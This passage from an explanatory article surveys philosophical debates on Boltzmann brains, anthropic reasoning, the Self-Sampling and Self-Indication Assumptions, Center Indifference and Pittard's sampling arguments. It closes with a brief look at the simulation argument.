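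### Why coherence counts now when it did not before

Dogramaci earlier dismissed the appeal to coherence because most coherent streams of experience belong to Boltzmann brains. The later argument starts from a low prior and uses coherence to compare probabilities rather than count brains.

Suppose your prior credence in being a Boltzmann brain is one in a hundred, and a Boltzmann brain has a one in a million chance of coherent experiences. Your prior credence in being a Boltzmann brain with coherent experiences is then one in a hundred million. If ordinary observers always have coherent experiences, finding that yours are coherent reduces your credence in being a Boltzmann brain from one in a hundred to about one in a hundred million. It also very slightly raises your credence in being a *coherent* Boltzmann brain, because it eliminates some of the alternatives. Dogramaci and Schoenfield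 accept this. Similarly, seeming to see a cup of coffee raises the probability that you are hallucinating coffee, but not the probability that you are hallucinating.

This calculation doesn't use the number of coherent Boltzmann brains in the universe. The sceptic's objection, that learning how many there are should make you more confident that you are one of them, repeats step 2. If you keep the low prior and the likelihoods, they determine what you must believe about yourself, and the sceptic still needs an argument that the number of Boltzmann brains should override them.

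### What if the evidence is misleading in some other way?

Dogramaci and Schoenfield consider only two possibilities, that you are a Boltzmann brain and that you are an ordinary observer. They assume that philosophers have already given us reason to neglect demons, vats and similar deceptions. Pittard objects that a hypothesis can be negligible at first and become serious when you receive surprising evidence, as the fishy hypotheses do in version 2 of the pill bottle. He therefore accepts that you should not think you are a Boltzmann brain, but denies that this disposes of scepticism. He divides the possibilities into four:

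1. **Superabundance:** Boltzmann brains really do make up the large majority of brains that are ever in states like yours.
2. **Misleading science:** They do not, although cosmologists agree that well-supported models predict that they do.
3. **Misleading appearances:** They do not, and cosmologists have reached no such agreement, but you receive evidence that strongly suggests they have.
4. **No concern:** They do not, cosmologists have reached no such agreement, and you never receive strong evidence of one.

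Before you hear about Boltzmann brains, you should give nearly all your credence to "no concern". Once you seem to have read many articles reporting a consensus, you can rule out "no concern". If Center Indifference is true, you also can't both accept superabundance and keep trusting your senses and memory. If appearances are misleading, you are dreaming, in a deceptive simulation or the victim of a vast conspiracy. To keep your ordinary view of the world, you must therefore be confident that the science is misleading. Pittard argues that this may be unreasonable if the science seems strong enough.

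Pittard follows version 3 of the pill bottle in explaining why you should not conclude that you are a Boltzmann brain, even though the apparent science suggests that you are. A random brain would need extraordinary luck to have rich, coherent memories about cosmology. The hypothesis of misleading appearances covers every other way you could have those memories without a real consensus, including many that would produce coherent memories much more readily.

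Someone might object that this conclusion undermines itself too, because a person who is hallucinating can't trust their philosophical reasoning. Pittard replies that many of these deceptions would affect your perception or memory but not your reasoning. For example, a simulation could show you false news about cosmologists without impairing your logic.

To show that evidence can overcome a presumption against scepticism, Pittard imagines collecting 100 ordinary coins from the dry cleaner, the sofa and public fountains, then tossing each once in some woods, far from any observer. All of them land tails. The probability that 100 fair coins all land the same way is 1/2⁹⁹, or about one in 6 × 10²⁹. Suppose you begin with a credence of only one in a billion that you are in a vivid dream or that someone is manipulating your experiences, and that one in a thousand such cases would include a uniform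 run of coins. A dream or manipulation would still be more than 10¹⁷ times as probable as chance. Pittard thinks other explanations, such as a spirit or a very sophisticated trickster controlling the coins, are arguably more far-fetched than a dream.

In *A Bayesian analysis of self-undermining arguments in physics*, the philosopher David Wallace (2022) uses a presumption against scepticism to reject a Boltzmann-dominated cosmology. He distinguishes primary evidence, such as experimental results, from proximal evidence, the records and testimony through which you know about those results. He assumes that, given your proximal evidence, that evidence is very probably reliable. But if the cosmology were true, your proximal evidence would very probably be unreliable. If the overall chance that it is unreliable is 1 per cent, and the chance is 99 per cent if the cosmology is true, then the cosmology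 can't be much more than 1 per cent probable.

Pittard replies that a low prior for deception does not justify Wallace's assumption. Suppose the prior chance of receiving this evidence was one in a million, and the prior chance of receiving it through deception was six in ten million. Deception was very improbable at the start, but the probability that you were deceived is 0.6 once you have the evidence. Wallace would need a presumption that no evidence could overturn, and the coins make that hard to accept.

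Avni reaches the opposite verdict about Boltzmann brains. He argues that if you seem to remember very strong evidence for a Boltzmann-dominated universe, you should be confident that you are a Boltzmann brain. If you suppose that you are an ordinary observer, you should trust the evidence and think such a universe much more probable than not, perhaps 100 to 1. If you suppose that you are in such a universe, you should think you are much more likely to be a Boltzmann brain than an ordinary observer, perhaps also 100 to 1. Being a Boltzmann brain in a Boltzmann-dominated universe is then 10,000 times as probable as being an ordinary observer in an ordinary universe. Avni concludes that supposing you are a Boltzmann brain can support the hypothesis that there are many of them, even though you then no longer trust your memories of the science.

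Pittard rejects the first of these comparisons. Even if you are not a Boltzmann brain, you may not have read real science, because you might be dreaming or the victim of a hoax. He argues that you may reasonably think such a deception more probable than being a Boltzmann brain with your memories. By Avni's own reasoning, being a Boltzmann brain is in turn far more probable than being an ordinary observer in a Boltzmann-dominated universe. So even supposing that you are not a Boltzmann brain, you need not be confident in the cosmology.

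Pittard concedes that the present evidence is too weak to put much pressure on anyone to accept misleading appearances. It would not be very surprising if the leading models were wrong about Boltzmann brains. He is concerned with a future in which the evidence for them seems as strong as the evidence that there are many galaxies. Even then, the case would differ from the coins if there were still an undramatic explanation, such as Maggiani's limit on how far into the future ΛCDM can be trusted. The science would then be misleading, but cosmologists need not have been wrong about anything they have observed.

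## Jupiter, sampled brains and the question of which observer you are

Whether you can accept a Boltzmann-dominated universe and still trust your senses depends on whether you should regard yourself as a random pick from the observers who share your evidence. This is a question about anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that you are a particular observer. Some of this reasoning is common sense. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gives the example of a telephone poll, which can't tell you the opinions of people who have no telephone. Other cases are more disputed, and most of the disputes involve the Self-Sampling and Self-Indication Assumptions.

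Self-sampling treats you as a random pick from a group of observers, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this group your reference class. Self-indication multiplies the prior probability of each theory by the number of observers it implies. You can accept self-sampling without self-indication, but the results are very different.

### Are there people on Jupiter?

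In *Are We Typical?*, the physicists Hartle and Srednicki (2007) compare a theory that predicts intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere with one that predicts none. Jupiter is much larger than Earth, so if there are any Jovians, they probably outnumber us. Carroll puts their number at 10¹² and gives the two theories even odds. Suppose there are 10¹⁰ humans.

If the Jovians exist, a random intelligent being in the solar system has a chance of 10¹⁰ / (10¹⁰ + 10¹²), or 1/101, of being human. If they don't, the chance is 1. Under self-sampling, the fact that you are human therefore changes the odds on Jovians from 1:1 to 1:101, a credence of 1/102. This makes you 99 per cent sure that Jupiter has no inhabitants, even though you haven't observed it. Self-indication cancels this effect. The theory with Jovians implies 101 times as many observers, so its odds start at 101:1, and the factor of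 1/101 brings them back to 1:1, a credence of 1/2.

Self-indication gives a sensible answer about Jupiter but causes trouble elsewhere. Suppose two cosmological theories are equally plausible, but one predicts ten trillion intelligent species and the other predicts ten. A philosopher who accepts self-indication will be a trillion times more confident in the first theory. Almost no experiment could change this philosopher's mind, because the chance that the experimenters were careless or dishonest is surely greater than one in a trillion. Bostrom calls this the problem of the presumptuous philosopher.

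Hartle and Srednicki reject the step that makes a correction necessary. The factor of 1/101 would be right if someone had drawn one intelligent being by lot from the whole solar system and found that it was human, but nobody has done this. They use the term "selection fallacy" for reasoning as if someone had. They point out that there are two of them, both human, and that applying the factor twice would clearly be wrong. We know how many humans there are and nothing about how many Jovians there are, so we should judge each theory by how well it predicts the humans. A footnote describes an early example of assuming that we are typical. In 1698 Christiaan Huygens assumed that Earth was an ordinary planet and concluded that the other planets must have some liquid that serves the same purpose as water.

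Self-sampling rules out Boltzmann brains in the same way as Jovians. If your evidence is that you are an ordinary observer, its likelihood is the fraction of all observers who are ordinary. Carroll estimates this fraction as about 1 if the universe is short-lived and about e^(−10¹²²) if it lasts long enough for Boltzmann brains to dominate. Almost any choice of priors then leads you to favour the short-lived universe, unless you also accept self-indication, which cancels the penalty on the long-lived one. Physicists usually argue this way, but Carroll rejects the argument because he thinks you lack evidence that you are an ordinary observer.

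Page's argument needs only the evidence that your observations are orderly. Suppose there are 100 possible orderly observations and 999,900 disorderly ones. If all observers are ordinary, each orderly observation has a probability of 1/100. If Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers and their observations are spread evenly over all the possibilities, that probability falls to about one in a million. Your orderly observation then favours the universe without Boltzmann brains by a factor of 10,000. Page accepts that theories with Boltzmann brains may be simpler and so have higher priors, but he expects the real factor to be large enough to outweigh this.

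Page still treats your observation as a random draw from all the observations in the universe, the kind of step that Hartle and Srednicki call a fallacy. According to another of their footnotes, Page told them privately that the weighting arises naturally in his own version of quantum mechanics, whose basic quantities represent conscious perceptions. Without a physical reason like this for the weighting, his argument depends on self-sampling.

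### Observers with exactly your data

Neal wants to do without both assumptions. He advises you to use everything you remember, including the name of your kindergarten teacher, and ask how likely each theory makes it that someone with all those memories exists. Jovians don't have your memories, so their existence doesn't change this probability, and your credence in them stays at 1/2. Neal calls this Full Non-indexical Conditioning, because your evidence is that *someone* has these memories, not that you do.

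Pittard's example of an urn of red and blue marbles shows where the method fails. Neal can describe your evidence as: a person with exactly your memories drew a red marble. If there is only one such person, this raises your credence that most of the marbles are red, as it should. But if the universe contains enough people with your memories up to the draw, some will draw red and others blue whatever the mixture, so learning that someone drew red gives you no evidence about the mixture.

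Neal mostly avoids this problem by considering only universes too small to contain exact duplicates. He estimates that human brains could hold about 10^(3 × 10¹⁰) different sets of memories, while even a visible universe full of inhabited planets would produce only about 10⁴² observers. A Boltzmann-dominated universe is far too large for his method because it contains vast numbers of brains with your memories.

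Carroll therefore adds that once you have used all your data, you should treat yourself as a random member of the class of observers who share it. He presents this step as part of Neal's proposal. It makes the marble informative again and still gives no reason to doubt that there are Jovians. But most members of the class are Boltzmann brains, so Carroll says the step does not solve the Boltzmann problem. Dogramaci also tells you to use all your evidence, but he rejects this step because he counts your life on Earth as part of that evidence.

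In *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009), Srednicki and Hartle reject it for a different reason. They divide a cosmology into a physical theory and a "xerographic distribution", which assigns a probability to our being each of the copies of our data that the theory contains. Under a uniform distribution, we are almost certainly Boltzmann brains. If we instead choose a distribution that gives weight only to copies near a Big Bang, we are probably ordinary observers. They admit that we do not know we are not Boltzmann brains, but they choose the second distribution because it yields a theory we can test.

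*Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) explains why this scheme is attractive. A Boltzmann-dominated theory combined with a uniform distribution predicts that our next experiments will produce disorder unrelated to our past results. We want to reject that combination without necessarily giving up the physical theory, and the scheme lets us reject only the distribution.

Carroll replies that this "seems like cheating", because it picks out observers by whether their apparent evidence of an orderly past is accurate, which they can't check. He also doubts that anyone can draw the line in a principled way. Some observers who formed by chance would work out the laws of physics more or less correctly, while plenty of ordinary people have wildly inaccurate memories.

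Kotzen also argues, against Hartle and Srednicki, that we can't coherently believe both that most observers are Boltzmann brains and that we probably aren't. His objection is hard to answer if these observers share all your data and you admit that you don't know which of them you are, because you then need some reason to think that you belong to the small minority. Wanting a testable theory is a good reason for a physicist to work with a particular distribution, but it doesn't make that distribution more likely to be correct. Dogramaci and Schoenfield do offer a reason, which is that you were entitled to a very low credence in being a Boltzmann brain before you heard any cosmology.

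### The case against Center Indifference

Center Indifference states the disputed step precisely. Elga proposed a principle of this kind in 2004, and David Builes defended a version of it in 2024. A centered world is a possible world with one individual and one time marked on it, like a map with an arrow showing where you are. If c₁ and c₂ are centered worlds within the same possible world, and both are compatible with your evidence, then

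Cr(c₁ | c₁ or c₂) = 1/2,

where Cr is your credence. If a world contains 1,000 observers with your evidence and 999 of them are Boltzmann brains, your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain in that world should be 999/1,000.

This principle is weaker than self-sampling. It doesn't count against Jovians, since your evidence already rules out that you are one, and it doesn't tell you how to compare different worlds. It is motivated by the fact that c₁ and c₂ agree completely about what the world is like. You might prefer one cosmology to another because it is simpler, but neither position within a single world is simpler than the other, so it seems arbitrary to favour one.

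Builes accepts that the principle raises a serious sceptical threat. He suggests avoiding the threat by adopting presentism, the view that only present things exist, and requiring indifference only between observers who exist now. This would exclude Boltzmann brains in the distant future.

Dogramaci and Schoenfield argue that the principle has absurd consequences. Let E be your total evidence, BB the claim that you are a Boltzmann brain, and H the hypothesis that the vast majority of brains with evidence E, say at least 99 per cent, are Boltzmann brains. Their argument has two premises:

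- **Lemma:** Pr(BB | E and not-H) < Pr(BB | E and H). This follows directly from Center Indifference. If H is true, your credence in BB should be at least 0.99, and if H is false, it should be lower.
- **Defeat:** Pr(H | BB) = Pr(H | BB and E) < 1/2. If you are a Boltzmann brain, your experiences are random, so they tell you nothing about the universe. All you have is the fact that there is one Boltzmann brain, which isn't enough to make such a specific hypothesis probable.

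Support of this kind is symmetric, so if H makes it more likely that you are a Boltzmann brain, being one makes H more likely. Lemma therefore implies that, given your evidence, H is more probable if you are a Boltzmann brain than if you are an ordinary observer. According to Defeat, H's probability given your evidence is below 1/2 if you are a Boltzmann brain, so it must also be below 1/2 if you are an ordinary observer.

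This holds whatever your evidence is. Even assuming you are an ordinary observer with reliable senses, you could never become confident that most brains with your evidence are Boltzmann brains, not even if you saw a universe full of them. Dogramaci and Schoenfield find this absurd and reject Center Indifference. They add that Carroll can't explain this limit on your confidence by appealing to instability, since an ordinary observer who believes in Boltzmann brains has no reason to distrust the evidence for them.

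They think Center Indifference seems plausible because it usually makes sense to reason about yourself as you would about a random person with the same evidence. But if *you* are a Boltzmann brain, your evidence is worthless, whereas if a random duplicate of you is one, you may still be an ordinary observer with good evidence.

### A sample of 1,000 brains

Pittard agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises and would be absurd, but he rejects Defeat. He asks you to imagine a virtual world where some simulated people have reliable beliefs about their world and the others have random beliefs. You pick one person at random and learn only what that person believes. You can then restate both premises about this person instead of yourself. Lemma is undeniable because you did pick at random, and Defeat looks as plausible as before. Together they imply that, even if you knew the person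 was reliable, their beliefs could never make you confident that most people with those beliefs have random ones. But a reliable person might have just done a survey showing exactly this. Defeat must therefore be wrong in this case, which doesn't involve Center Indifference, and the original Defeat is open to the same suspicion.

Pittard traces the error to the content of H, which concerns only brains with evidence E, not brains in general. Even if Boltzmann brains are rare, they may be the only brains with evidence that a reliable observer would hardly ever get.

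Suppose a machine randomly samples 1,000 brains from all the brains in history that have orderly experiences. You see it report that all 1,000 are Boltzmann brains. Pittard assumes that ordinary observers read such a machine correctly, and that a Boltzmann brain that seems to see a result is equally likely to see any count from 0 to 1,000.

Suppose first that there is one Boltzmann brain for every 1,000 ordinary observers. The chance that a genuine sample contains only Boltzmann brains is (1/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰, less than one in 10³⁰⁰⁰. A Boltzmann brain has a 1/1,001 chance of seeming to see that result. So although ordinary observers are a thousand times more common, the expected number of Boltzmann brains with this evidence is about 10²⁹⁹⁴ times that of ordinary observers.

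If there are x Boltzmann brains for every ordinary observer, the expected share of Boltzmann brains among those who seem to see "1,000" is

x / (x + 1,001 × (x / (x + 1))¹⁰⁰⁰).

The formula gives these values:

| Boltzmann brains per ordinary observer | Chance that a genuine sample is all Boltzmann brains | Expected share of Boltzmann brains among those who see "1,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | less than 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ | almost 1 |
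| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.9995 |
| 999 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Ordinary observers almost never get this result when Boltzmann brains are fairly rare. When Boltzmann brains are extremely common, they outnumber the ordinary observers who get it. The share is lowest between these extremes, at about 0.73, when there are 999 Boltzmann brains for every ordinary observer.

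A share of 0.73 need not make H false, even though H requires 99 per cent. Pittard argues that there may be so few brains, compared with all the experiences a brain could have, that probably only one ever has exactly this evidence. There is then a 73 per cent chance that it is a Boltzmann brain. If it is, 100 per cent of the brains with this evidence are Boltzmann brains and H is true. So H can be more likely than not even if you are a Boltzmann brain, contrary to Defeat.

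This reply depends on brains being sparse, but a Boltzmann-dominated universe would be crowded with them. However, the share falls below 99 per cent only if there are between about 155 and 98,094 Boltzmann brains for every ordinary observer. Carroll's estimates for a Boltzmann-dominated universe are so far above this range that nearly all the brains with this evidence would be Boltzmann brains anyway. Defeat could still hold if you thought the universe was probably crowded, with a ratio in this range, but the cosmology gives you no reason to think so.

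Dogramaci and Schoenfield have a fallback argument that doesn't require the probability of H to be below 1/2, only that your evidence has no bearing on H if you are a Boltzmann brain. Center Indifference then implies that H is less probable given an ordinary observer's survey of the universe than given only that you are a Boltzmann brain. This also sounds absurd, but Pittard denies that your evidence would have no bearing on H. If Boltzmann brains are sparse and you know only that you are one, you should expect that no brain has evidence E, in which case H is false. If you then learn that you have E, you are probably the only brain that does, in which case H is true. A Boltzmann brain can't learn anything about distant galaxies from its random experiences, but it can learn that a Boltzmann brain has had them.

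He gives a similar answer to the point about random duplicates. Your evidence E is about your own experiences, so the proper comparison is with a random duplicate who is a Boltzmann brain and goes on to have those experiences, not with one who is merely a Boltzmann brain while you have them.

Pittard's reply removes the main objection to Center Indifference but doesn't show that the principle is true. The remaining argument for the principle is that favouring one position over another in the same world seems arbitrary. Dogramaci and Schoenfield deny that this is arbitrary when the prior and the likelihoods both favour being an ordinary observer.

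### Simulated people

The simulation argument raises the same question. Bostrom and Chalmers argue that you are probably a computer simulation unless something, such as technical obstacles or a ban, prevents simulated minds from becoming very common. Dogramaci and Schoenfield reply that the probability that you are simulated depends both on the number of simulated minds and on whether your experiences are more likely if you are simulated than if you are not.

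Some experiences would be good evidence that you are in a simulation. In an example of Kotzen's, a line of text runs across your visual field, telling you that you are in the Matrix and that someone is trying to get you out. You would be much more likely to see this in a simulation than outside one. Ordinary experiences are harder to assess. A programmer could give simulated people experiences as orderly as yours, so the argument from coherence may not help. Dogramaci and Schoenfield do not estimate the likelihoods for simulations and leave the question open.
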